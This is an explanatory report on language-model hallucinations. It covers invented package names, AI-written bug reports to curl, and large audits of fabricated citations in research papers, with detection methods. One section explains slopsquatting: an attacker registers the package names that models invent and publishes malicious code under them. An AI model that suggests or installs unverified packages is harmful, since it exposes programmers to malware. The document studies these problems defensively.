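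Better models invent fewer package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the names they mentioned were invented. The rates are higher for small models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of their Python package names were invented. Giving the models retrieved information beforehand cut this to 11.5%.

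Even with a registry, a checker can mistake a real package for an invented one, because the name in the code may differ from the name in the registry. Python programmers, for example, install "scikit-image" but write "skimage" in their code. In his earlier results, Churilov counted many such names as hallucinations. After he corrected this and checked every name against the live registries, the measured hallucination rates fell by about a fifth.

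### When someone registers the invented name

Installing a package is one of the few situations in which a name is checked automatically. If the name isn't in the registry, the command fails, however convincing the name looks. But this protection lasts only until someone registers the name. Anyone can upload a package, and the registry doesn't review first uploads. An attacker can ask a model for code, note the package names it invents, and publish malicious code under one of them. The next programmer who gets the same suggestion will install the malicious package without seeing an error.

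Programmers call this "slopsquatting". Nesbitt (2025) writes in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* that the name came out of a conversation in April 2025 about registries' records of failed installs. Those records show which missing packages people are trying to install, and so which names would be most valuable to an attacker.

An early experiment showed that people do install such packages. The programmer Willison describes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* how Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, found that models kept recommending "huggingface-cli", when the real package is called "huggingface_hub". Lanyado published a harmless package under the wrong name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of these may have come from automated systems that copy whole registries.

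Churilov has the best evidence on how often strangers register invented names. Of 2,282 names that the five models invented, 25 (about 1%) had been registered within roughly six months. At least one of these carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov accidentally published a list of the names that all five models invented. Those names were registered no more often than the others, but the study was too small to detect a moderate increase. Attacks through newly invented names therefore seem rare so far. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

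In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 of the 823 package names given by models that run on a user's own computer. About half of the 179 were already on PyPI, and the paper describes these as squats or low-quality lookalikes. But the classifier judged them by their descriptions and other registry details, and at least one, "taskgraph", belongs to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The result is stronger evidence that a successful install proves little about a package than that attackers own half of the flagged names.

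Attackers can write convincing instructions for a fake package and set up a project page that imitates a real one, so even a careful programmer may be deceived. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) call this problem "the illusion of verification" in *Package Hallucinations*, a shorter account of their work. A programmer has to check who published the package, how long it has existed and what its code does. Fabricated references rarely pose this problem, because hardly anyone would write a paper to match an invented citation.

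### Bug reports to curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have had to check large numbers of AI-written security reports. Many of the early ones described flaws that did not exist. In a May 2025 statement quoted by Willison, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project had not seen one valid security report made with AI help. He compared the AI-written reports to an attack that overwhelms a server with traffic and said he would ban anyone who sent one.

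If a security report names a function that curl doesn't have, the maintainers can find this out in seconds by searching the source code. A false claim about a function that does exist takes longer to refute, because someone has to follow the code or try to reproduce the attack. The maintainers can't ignore a report that sounds wrong, since curl runs on billions of devices and a real flaw could do great damage.

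Stenberg's later figures give a rough idea of how much time false reports take to review. In April 2026 he was spending hours a day on security reports, and in May the project was receiving slightly more than one a day, so each report probably took him an hour or more, plus his colleagues' time. Most of the reports were good by then, and a false report may take more or less time than a good one.

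The reports improved quickly. Later in 2025 a researcher, Joshua Rogers, used AI tools to compile a long list of possible problems in curl, and many were real, though mostly minor. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a February 2026 talk in which Stenberg said he had received many poor reports but had also found that AI tools sometimes catch flaws that other tools miss. By April he was calling many of the reports "really good". *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as saying in May that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and that their quality was "way higher than ever before".

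The maintainers confirm about 15% to 16% of the reports as security vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. By the project's own count, about another 43% describe ordinary bugs. So somewhat more than half of the reports describe a real defect, and almost all of them now show signs of AI use.

Better models are probably the main reason for the change. But curl also stopped paying rewards for reports early in 2026, which must have put off some people who were submitting whatever a model produced. The loss of rewards can't explain why good reports became more common, though. Developers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend.

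The errors that remain can be harder to spot than a nonexistent function. One batch of 45 AI findings in 2026 contained five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three items that weren't bugs, and one that described curl's correct code as the flaw and recommended a replacement that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Every function in such a report can be real, so only someone who works through the logic will see the mistake.

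### What exposed each error

Each of these errors could pass at least one reasonable check:

| False detail | What exposed it | A check it could pass |
|---|---|---|
| "Basilar ganglia" | A neurologist noticed the word | Comparing the report with the scan |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | A chemist noticed the phrase | Searching for it in published papers |
| Advice on where to operate for placenta percreta | Specialists who had planted the claim | Looking up all the references |
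| Invented package name | The registry had no such package | Installing it after someone registers the name |
| Invented flaw in curl | Maintainers read or ran the code | Searching for a function that does exist |

Running a test is the most reliable of these methods when the claim predicts a definite result. Anyone who has curl and a certain input can test a report that the input will crash the program. But if the report is vague about the steps, one failed attempt proves little, and the maintainers have to keep trying variations. The sender could run the same test first, which would save several maintainers from repeating the work.

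Nobody can test a medical report or a description of a laboratory method by running it, and specialists can't be relied on to notice a wrong word. Moore noticed "basilar", which dozens of authors and reviewers had missed, and nobody knows how many similar errors remain unnoticed. Matsubara and colleagues recommend checking the claims that could do the most harm against current guidelines. This would have exposed the advice about placenta percreta, because the standard of care is still to refer patients to specialist centres. It would probably not have caught "basilar ganglia", since a reviewer would have had to doubt the name before looking it up.

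## Audits of published research

Court cases and newspaper investigations cover only the invented references that somebody noticed. To estimate how many there are in research, several teams have checked every reference their software could read in large collections of papers.

The results depend heavily on whether researchers count references or papers. In fifty survey papers about AI, İlter found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 he could check (0.14%), but four of the fifty papers (8%) contained at least one. The share of references is the base rate for judging whether a particular reference is real, while an editor can use the share of papers to estimate how many submissions will need correcting. Converting one into the other requires knowing how much the fabrications cluster. If the 13 had been in 13 different papers, they would have affected 26% of the surveys.

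### Counting the rise above a baseline

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. (They are a different team from Zhao, Tang and Qian, who tested four models.) The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social sciences and law) and PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). Most papers on the first three are preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review.

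The researchers searched for each title in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the others were news articles or websites, or had titles that the software had misread. A language model removed the non-academic entries and the software extracted the titles again, which left 1.54% of the references unmatched. The researchers then searched for these in Google Scholar.

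A reference that fails all these searches may still be real, because no index is complete. So the researchers did not judge references one by one. They measured how often references went unmatched before language models were in wide use, treated that rate as the normal level of failure, and counted only the rise above it:

share invented ≈ share unmatched now − share unmatched before language models

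Suppose 600 of every 100,000 references used to go unmatched and 1,000 do now. About 400 of those 1,000 are probably invented, or 0.4% of all references. Each unmatched reference therefore has a 40% chance of being invented, but this design can't show which ones are.

The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose in all four collections. This is how far above the baseline it was by August 2025:

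| Collection | Papers checked | Share of references estimated to be invented | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The headline estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 is less certain than such an exact figure suggests. It is partly a projection, which assumes that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August total, and its figure must have been scaled up from the sample, which is too small to contain 8,140 invented references a month at a rate of 0.27%.

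The estimate also assumes that ordinary failures have stayed equally common, but they could have become more common for two reasons. Indexes take time to add new works, so the newest papers may cite more works that are not yet indexed. AI researchers also cite many blog posts and model descriptions, and İlter's software failed to recognise 79 such entries in his fifty papers. The language model and the Google Scholar search should have removed most of these false alarms, but probably not all.

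Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that AI is responsible for the rise in invented references. They estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found more invented references in subfields that used it more (a correlation of 0.44). Fast-moving subfields might both use more AI and cite more works that are too new for the indexes, which would then be miscounted as invented. But individual manuscripts with more signs of AI writing also had more invented references, and the rise appears in biology and medicine as well as in computer science.

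Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It compares only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors counts as genuine. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented reference can pass once a few authors have copied it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and are there only because papers cite them.

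Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. So the rise can't come mainly from a few authors who generate whole reference lists. SSRN is a partial exception, since that second share rose by 2.0 points there.

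The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research assistants started to supply citations around then. Researchers who studied biomedical journals suggest that AI-assisted papers took until then to get through publication. Publication delays can't explain the timing on arXiv, where papers appear soon after submission, so a change in the tools or in how people used them seems more likely.

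### What moderators and journals let through

Before a paper appears on arXiv, moderators use software to help check that it is suitable. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, accepted manuscripts contained 78.8% of all the invented references.

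The moderators weren't looking for invented references, so this result is better than it sounds. If the ratio of 4.5 held throughout, the rejected manuscripts contained only about 6% of all submitted references but 21% of the invented ones. Moderation therefore removed far more fabrications than random selection would have, presumably because careless papers have other faults too. This doesn't show whether the moderators would have recognised an invented reference if they had examined it.

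The researchers also checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Peer reviewers and editors therefore removed at most 14.7% of them, and the authors may have removed some of those themselves when they noticed them or shortened the list. The comparison covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it leaves out any paper that reviewers rejected because of its references and no other journal took.

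Prestigious journals are only partly protected from invented references. Zhao and colleagues ranked the biomedical journals by impact and found clearly fewer in the top tenth and clearly more in the bottom tenth. In the journals between them, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% of references, with no consistent trend.

### One biomedical paper in 277

The best-known figures come from a letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who audited about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

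These figures are shares of papers. The share of references that were fabricated is much smaller, about one in 24,000 over the whole period (4,046 of 97.1 million). Press reports mention a twelvefold increase in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026.

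The software looked up the DOI or PubMed number attached to each reference and compared the record with the cited title. If they didn't match, it searched for the title in four databases, including Google Scholar. Topaz and colleagues called a reference fabricated if none of the four had the title, and a reference error if the title was real but the identifier belonged to something else. They estimated that 91% of the 4,046 references they classed as fabricated really were, so about 360 may be genuine.

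The audit probably missed most of the fabrications. Practical Neurology notes that the audit did not estimate its recall, the share of fabrications it flags. It could examine only references with an identifier, which left out 23% of references. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so by design the audit counted one only if the reference carried another work's identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' software often adds the wrong identifier while trying to find a match. If so, the audit found fabrications mainly where that software made a mistake.

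The *Lancet* letter's count of invented references appears to be far too low. At the rate in Zhao and colleagues' baseline estimate for PubMed Central, and with about 51 references per paper, 10,000 papers would contain nearly 1,400 invented references, about 27 times the letter's figure for late 2025. Some of the gap may come from ordinary failures that Zhao and colleagues mistook for inventions, but the missing identifiers are probably the main reason. It seems safest to treat one in 277 as a minimum.

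In the worst example that Topaz and colleagues describe, a 2025 paper on surgery to divert urine after bladder removal, 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. Every fabricated reference fitted the narrow surgical topic, named real urologists as authors and was dated 2023 or 2024. Most of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references.

Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. This matters because doctors rely on reviews. The higher rate doesn't show that review authors were more careless, because reviews usually cite many more works and would contain more fabrications per paper even if each reference were just as likely to be fabricated as in other papers.

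Ella Flemyng, who is responsible for research integrity at Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that the letter gave too little detail about how the AI system worked. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics, called the analysis simplistic because it treated incidental references the same as those a conclusion depends on. This distinction doesn't change the count, but it matters for what journals should do. Two former medical editors argued in *The Lancet* that any paper with an invented reference should be retracted. Topaz would retract papers whose conclusions depend on the false references and correct the others. At the time of the audit, publishers had neither retracted nor corrected 98.4% of the affected papers, according to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the study.

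### Computing conferences

In three smaller audits, people searched by hand for the references that software had failed to find, a step that is impractical for 100 million references.

Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, published between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 citations. They checked these by hand and found that 1,301 were real academic works and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid: 603 were untraceable and 136 described a real work wrongly. Invalid citations made up 0.03% of all citations, but 1.07% of the papers had at least one.

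The share of papers with an invalid citation stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier average of 0.89% is the normal level of human error, AI could account for a little under half of the affected papers in 2025, or roughly 100. Some untraceable citations may also refer to real documents. One paper on hardware security cites an article that is missing from the journal's archive but that a consistent group of researchers keeps citing. Xu and colleagues think it may be an internal document.

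Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a much sharper rise at the three main conferences on language technology, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Of 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025, 295 cited at least one nonexistent work. There were 20 such papers in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings, the share was 3.7%. The researchers stopped checking a paper after finding one fabrication, so the study doesn't show what share of references were fabricated. They also checked mainly references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, so they may have missed other fabricated references.

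*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the organisers of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 of them.

The rise looks steeper at the language conferences than in the audit by Xu and colleagues partly because the starting points differ. When Sakai and colleagues found a paper similar to the one cited, they counted the citation as fabricated only if at least two key details, such as the title and authors, were wrong. This keeps most ordinary mistakes out of the 2024 figure, so the same number of new fabrications produces a larger multiple. When baselines differ, it is better to compare the added percentage points, which are 2.3 at the language conferences and 0.7 at the AI and security ones.

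In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) started with 113,588 references from 5,225 publications since 2021 on how people learn computing, and selected 464 suspicious ones to check by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid record and some of its details were provably false, such as a page range that did not exist. Thirty references in 14 papers met this standard, and all 14 papers were from 2025 or 2026. At the field's largest conference, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers had at least one. Language models are a likely cause, because people could have made the same mistakes in 2021, but no cases were found from before 2025.

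### How a rate of 17% became 0.14%

The first version of İlter's audit, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in the fifty surveys led to no identifiable work. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with others in the paper, he rechecked the data and found that most of it was an artifact of his software. In November he published a second version that replaced 17.0% with 0.14% and withdrew several conclusions.

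The software for the first version read references from PDF files, which record where letters go on a page but often not where one item ends and the next begins. When the space between a DOI and the web address after it disappeared, the software treated the whole string as one DOI. That string did not resolve, so the software labelled it a hallucinated identifier. Of the 154 citations with "broken links", 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 were missing part of a genuine identifier.

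Missing spaces also spoiled titles, so searches for real works failed. In other cases, the software treated pieces of tables and captions as citations. İlter later traced each of the 939 citations that the first version had called phantoms:

| What the 939 "phantoms" were | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works that the second audit confirmed automatically | 652 |
| Real works with a wrong detail, non-academic sources, or entries that could not be checked | 42 |
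| Entries that İlter reviewed by hand, none of them fabricated | 37 |
| Text that matched no reference, such as pieces of tables | 208 |

The first version flagged 939 references, none of which was fabricated, and missed all 13 fabrications. Nine of the 13 were in the 16 papers, out of fifty, from which it had extracted no citations. Those 16 papers held a third of the references.

The surveys covered only four and a half months, but the paper had described a steady rate over 16. Its averages for individual papers also could not be reproduced from the stored data. The 17% figure was far too high, although İlter had argued that it was a minimum because some of the citations his software couldn't classify were probably fake too.

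For the second version, he took the references from the papers' source files, which arXiv makes available. This recovered 9,281 references from all fifty papers. He also kept "not found" separate from "could not be checked", and he reviewed 326 doubtful entries by hand with help from an AI assistant. No second person checked his decisions. He gives an error range of 0.08% to 0.25% for the fabrication rate, but the true uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats the references as independent, and 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers.

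Any audit that reads PDFs can make the same errors. Xu et al. and Sakai et al. both used software to read PDFs, and most of the citations it flagged were not fabricated. At the language conferences, 2,950 papers had at least one suspicious citation, but only 10% of those papers were found to contain a fabrication. Both teams checked the flagged citations by hand, which guards against false alarms like İlter's, but they could still miss references that the software failed to extract.

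Zhao and colleagues read about 39% of their arXiv papers from PDFs and used the authors' source files for the rest. They also subtracted a baseline rate from earlier years, so references garbled by the software would distort the result only if the share it garbles changed over time.

Reference data can contain errors even when it comes from the publisher rather than from PDFs. Denny and colleagues used publisher-supplied data and examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. The most common explanation, in 229 cases, was that the publisher's copy of the reference was faulty and the printed paper was correct.

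These are the rates after all corrections:

| Audit | Papers | Share of references | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | 0.39% | Not comparable |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical, 2023 to February 2026 | 0.004% | 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security, 2020–2025 | 0.03% | 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology, 2025 | Not measured | 2.59% |
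| Denny and colleagues | Computing education, 2021–2026 | 0.03% | 2.3% at one conference in 2026 |
| İlter | AI surveys, September 2025 to January 2026 | 0.14% | 8% |

The audits' estimates of the share of references that are fabricated differ by a factor of nearly 100, mostly because the audits used different methods. The lowest estimate comes from the audit that counted a reference only if it had a borrowed identifier, and the highest from the one that counted every unexplained failure above the baseline. All the estimates are far below the rates at which models invent references in tests. Authors find most of their references without using models, and they presumably catch some of the fabricated ones.

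### Wholly invented or partly real

Ansari classified the 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025 by what was wrong with them. They came from 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. He judged 66 to be entirely invented and 27 to be mixtures of real and false details. Four mainly involved an identifier taken from another work, two were unfilled templates, and one had an invented title that fit a real researcher's work.

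The data came from GPTZero, the citation-checking company whose staff analysed Deloitte's footnotes. It scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff confirmed each fabrication. The company benefits from finding a large problem, but it published the full list, so anyone can check the references. The classification is harder to verify because Ansari did it alone, in three days, and no second person repeated it to measure agreement.

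He reports that every one of the 100 citations combined at least two kinds of deception, but his procedure gave each citation both a primary and a secondary category, so this result was almost guaranteed. His finding that 29 had a borrowed identifier as the secondary fault is better founded.

İlter found nearly the opposite pattern. Nine of his 13 fabrications were chimeric, and he couldn't connect the other four to any publication. Denny and colleagues fall in between:

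| Audit | Fabrications | Wholly invented | Partly real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 100 | 66% | 31% |
| Denny and colleagues | 30 | 43% | 57% |
| İlter | 13 | 31% | 69% |

The figure of 31% for Ansari includes the borrowed identifiers.

Chance may explain part of the difference, because five of İlter's nine chimeric references were in a single paper. But the difference probably comes mainly from how hard each researcher looked for a real work behind each false reference. İlter knew that the ContrastiveMix entry was partly real only because he found the true paper. Someone who searched for the exact title and listed authors and found nothing would have called the entry wholly invented. Ansari worked from GPTZero's notes, so some of his 66 may have real originals that nobody identified.

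The way researchers select suspicious references also affects which kinds of fabrication they find. Denny and colleagues looked for real titles with the wrong authors, and all 17 of their partly real references had at least some invented authors. An audit that compares only titles would have accepted these references, and so would the software used by Zhao and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. Partly real references may well therefore be more common than Ansari's figures suggest. According to an April 2026 feature in Nature, researchers who study the problem say that AI-generated references commonly combine fragments of real publications, though some are entirely made up.

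One of Ansari's examples, a NeurIPS paper's citation of "Neuralrgb-d", may have been copied from an earlier preprint, whose first version contains the same false entry. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the entry from that preprint, but someone writing the NeurIPS paper could also have copied it directly.

### Familiar names in unusual combinations

The audits found that invented references resemble real ones in some ways but not in others, which partly supports the idea that they look typical to experts.

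Zhao and colleagues could not tell which unmatched references were invented and which were ordinary matching failures, so they relied on how the mixture changed over time. Before language models, nearly all unmatched references were ordinary failures, but by 2025 many were invented. If the authors named in unmatched references become more prominent as the invented share grows, the invented references are probably responsible. The researchers estimated this relationship with a regression that controlled for field and month.

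On arXiv, author names in invented references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match any real researcher. But when a name did match someone working on a related subject, that person tended to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors cited in comparable real references. Prominent names appear more often in training text, so a model that completes a reference with likely words would be expected to produce them more often. A common invented name might also match a prolific researcher by accident, though requiring a related subject should limit this.

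Specialists find well-known names reassuring. One reference that Denny and colleagues found has a real title, conference and DOI, but credits the paper to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox. All three are prominent in computing education, but none wrote it. The invented urology references also listed real urologists as authors.

Invented references combine author names in less typical ways than real ones do, and they list fewer authors. In many sciences, the last author is the senior researcher who runs the laboratory, but this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in the invented references. A model can learn which names go with a topic without learning which researchers supervise the others.

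This difference is useful for studying thousands of references, but it would hardly help someone reading one. If, for example, the last author were the more senior in 70% of real references and 58% of invented ones, a reference with the order reversed would be about 1.4 times as likely to be invented as the average reference (0.42/0.30). If 0.4% of all references were invented, that would raise the chance to about 0.6%. The reader would also have to know or look up both authors' seniority, and could look up the paper itself in the same time.

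Prominent authors are also overrepresented among the real references in papers that contain invented ones. So a reference list full of famous names may be a sign that AI helped choose it, but it doesn't show that any of the references are false.

Other names are too ordinary. İlter found two real AI systems credited to "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa" and "Johnson, Peter; Davis, Emily", and another entry had an author called "The AI Guy". One of the NeurIPS fabrications listed "John Smith and Jane Doe" as its authors. The reader who commented on the *Lancet* audit searched reference lists for entries naming both a J. Doe and a J. Smith, and reports finding more than 300 suspicious articles. A search like this finds only the crudest fabrications, which a reader should have noticed.

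### Whether reviewers read these references

Each NeurIPS paper had three to five reviewers, but entries credited to "Firstname Lastname" and to John Smith and Jane Doe were still published. A reviewer who read either entry could have seen that something was wrong without knowing the field. These entries are strong evidence that reviewers left some references unread, but only a few of the 100 are this obvious.

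The urology paper also suggests that reviewers didn't examine its references. If a specialist who considered each entry had only a 10% chance of doubting any one fabrication, the chance of doubting at least one of the 18 would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But this assumes the misses are independent. All 18 had real urologists as authors and recent dates, so a reviewer who found one convincing might have found them all so.

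The typical affected paper has one or two fabrications among dozens of references. Its reviewers may have skimmed past the false entry or read it and accepted it, and neither explanation is clearly better. Most reviewers in the survey by Xu and colleagues said they skim or ignore the reference list, so many of these references probably went unread. Ansari also cites GPTZero's finding of more than 50 fabrications in papers under review for another AI conference, ICLR 2026. Some of those papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10, so their reviewers either did not notice the fabrications or did not think them important.

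In all four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied, papers with invented references had last authors who had published less before 2023 than those of similar papers. The difference was 27% in PubMed Central and 62% to 73% in the other three. Papers by one person or a small team also had higher rates of invented references. Experienced authors may recognise more fakes, and a larger team has more people who might check. But experienced authors may also have had fewer fakes to catch, because they use AI less or already have their own reference libraries.

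Audits of published papers include only the fabrications that everyone missed, so they are poorly suited to showing whether a convincing appearance helps an invented reference survive. The preprints that later appeared in journals offer a better test, because about 15% of their invented references were removed before publication. If those were mostly the odd-looking ones, with placeholder names or implausible journals, then people were probably reading the references and missing the convincing ones. If they looked much like the 85% that stayed, appearance probably made little difference, and they may have been removed because somebody looked them up or cut the passage that cited them.

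## Which checks find fabrications

A reader can judge a reference by eye in seconds, or open the cited work and spend half an hour on the passage that matters. Slower checks generally expose more kinds of fabrication, but every check lets something through:

| Check | What the reader compares the reference with | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by eye | Their own idea of what is typical | Almost anything with ordinary details |
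| Asking the model again | What the model has learned | Titles close to a famous work |
| Following the link | A page at that address | Any entry with a working identifier |
| Searching for the title | Titles in an index | Real or nearly real titles with false authors |
| Comparing every field with one record | The full record of one work | Misrepresented sources and altered quotations |
| Reading the cited passage | The work itself | Wrong details in the entry, if the passage supports the claim |

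One chimeric entry that İlter found is a good test of all six checks. It gives the correct arXiv number for Self-Refine, a 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title.

### One altered reference and six checks

The entry looks normal because the added words suit a 2023 title, and only a reader who remembers who wrote Self-Refine would see that the authors are wrong. Reading an entry reliably exposes only crude fabrications, such as an author named "Firstname Lastname". But someone who reads a whole list can notice patterns that single lookups miss, such as the same invented co-authors on different papers.

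Asking a model about a reference works better when the question goes beyond whether the work exists. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had each of six models name 1,000 works on computing topics, then asked the same model three times, in separate sessions, who wrote each one. Models often gave the same authors each time for a real work and different authors for an invented one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.878 for GPT-4. The best yes-or-no question scored 0.887, and combining the two methods worked better still. Neither method worked well for the smallest models.

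The method fails when an invented title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and credited it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. A model that knows Self-Refine would probably credit the altered title to Madaan and colleagues every time, and the method would count the title as real because the answers agreed. A reader could compare those answers with the authors printed in the entry, but opening the arXiv page is quicker and more reliable. Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "impractically expensive" and say that a publication index would be more accurate.

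Asking a model whether a reference is valid can be less accurate than guessing. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and asked whether each was valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, scored 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. The researchers turned on search through a third-party service, which may not have given the models the search tools used in their makers' own products.

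Following the link makes the altered entry look more convincing, because the arXiv number leads to a page about Self-Refine. A wrong or broken link doesn't prove fabrication either. In his fifty surveys, İlter found 30 real works whose identifier led to a different work, more than twice the number of fabricated references. The ACM, a computing society, also displays some numbers that look like DOIs but lead nowhere because nobody has registered them.

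Many publishers block automated visitors, which is a further problem for software that tests links. When Rao and colleagues had models check their own links, the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of them. The researchers opened 600 such links in a real browser and found that 89% worked or led to a page that merely blocked access.

A title search would probably bring up the real Self-Refine paper, and a hurried reader might take it for the cited one. Software needs a threshold for how similar two titles must be to count as a match. Xu and colleagues accepted titles that were more than 90% similar, which allows for one or two changed words in a long title. The altered entry adds two words, so it could pass or fail. A stricter threshold would catch more entries like this one but also reject more real papers with typing errors in their titles.

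Searches can also turn up the fabrication itself. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that after the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his order, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the decision's full text and added links to the other invented cases it cited. Within days they had replaced the text with an image. Both databases have since occasionally linked an invented case to the real one with the same citation. They now put a warning on court decisions that discuss invented citations, and by June 2026 Lexis had marked 889 decisions and Westlaw 797.

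Comparing every field with the arXiv page exposes the altered entry in about a minute, because the page lists Madaan and colleagues and the entry does not. The fields must all be checked against one record, since finding the title in one place and the authors in another shows only that each exists. The arXiv number leads straight to the right record here, but a search for a heavily altered title may not find it.

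Some mismatches have innocent causes, such as authors renaming papers after posting them or errors in indexes. One survey credits a *Nature* feature to "Jo, A." instead of its two authors. İlter traces the error to the name of the illustrator, Paweł Jońca.

Misrepresented sources, altered quotations and wrong page numbers can be found only by reading the cited passage. Reading doesn't replace comparing the fields, though, because it might not expose the altered Self-Refine entry. Someone who follows the arXiv number and finds that the paper supports the survey's sentence could reasonably stop there without noticing the authors.

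### Software that checks reference lists

Software can check every reference, but it can miss a fabrication that resembles a real work, for much the same reason that a reader does. İlter's program looked up each identifier and searched for each title. It flagged 49 references as likely fabrications, either because it could not find them or because their identifiers led to a different work. Only five of the 49 were fabrications, so the program's precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 10%. Its recall was 38%, because it flagged five of the 13 fabrications. It classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones.

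İlter then added a comparison of authors' surnames. Only two of the nine chimeric references were among the 67 grouped as having similar titles but different authors. Five others had titles so altered that the search never found the real paper, so there were no authors to compare. The last two were in a group whose authors seemed to match. One chimeric entry, for example, would pass a surname comparison because it credits Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen, while the real paper is by Schramowski, Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen and two others.

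Author names were much more useful in a test of a free online checker, AtomGPT. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, entered the 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025. AtomGPT finds the closest paper in the Semantic Scholar index and calculates a score from 0 to 100:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

It labels a reference "verified" at 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. It gave 66 of the fabrications the lowest label, 28 the middle one and 6 the highest. Neralla and colleagues count the middle group as caught and report a detection rate of 94%. The rate is 66% if only the fabrications labeled "likely hallucinated" count as caught.

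These fabrications scored 62 on average for their titles but only 8 for their authors. An entry whose authors all fail to match can score at most 75, so AtomGPT should not verify the altered Self-Refine entry if it reads the authors correctly. AtomGPT does badly when a field is missing, because it then uses the title score for that field. One fabrication with a perfect title, a third of its authors right and no venue that the software could read scored 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3, so it passed as verified.

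A real paper can get as low an author score as a fabricated one if it is missing from Semantic Scholar, because the closest match will be a different paper with different authors. The test could not show how often this happens because every reference in it was fabricated, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Badalova and Mayr included real references when they tested five current tools. They used 104 references from three documents and had checked by hand that 71 were sound and 33 had a problem, such as an untraceable work or a wrong DOI. These rates follow from their counts:

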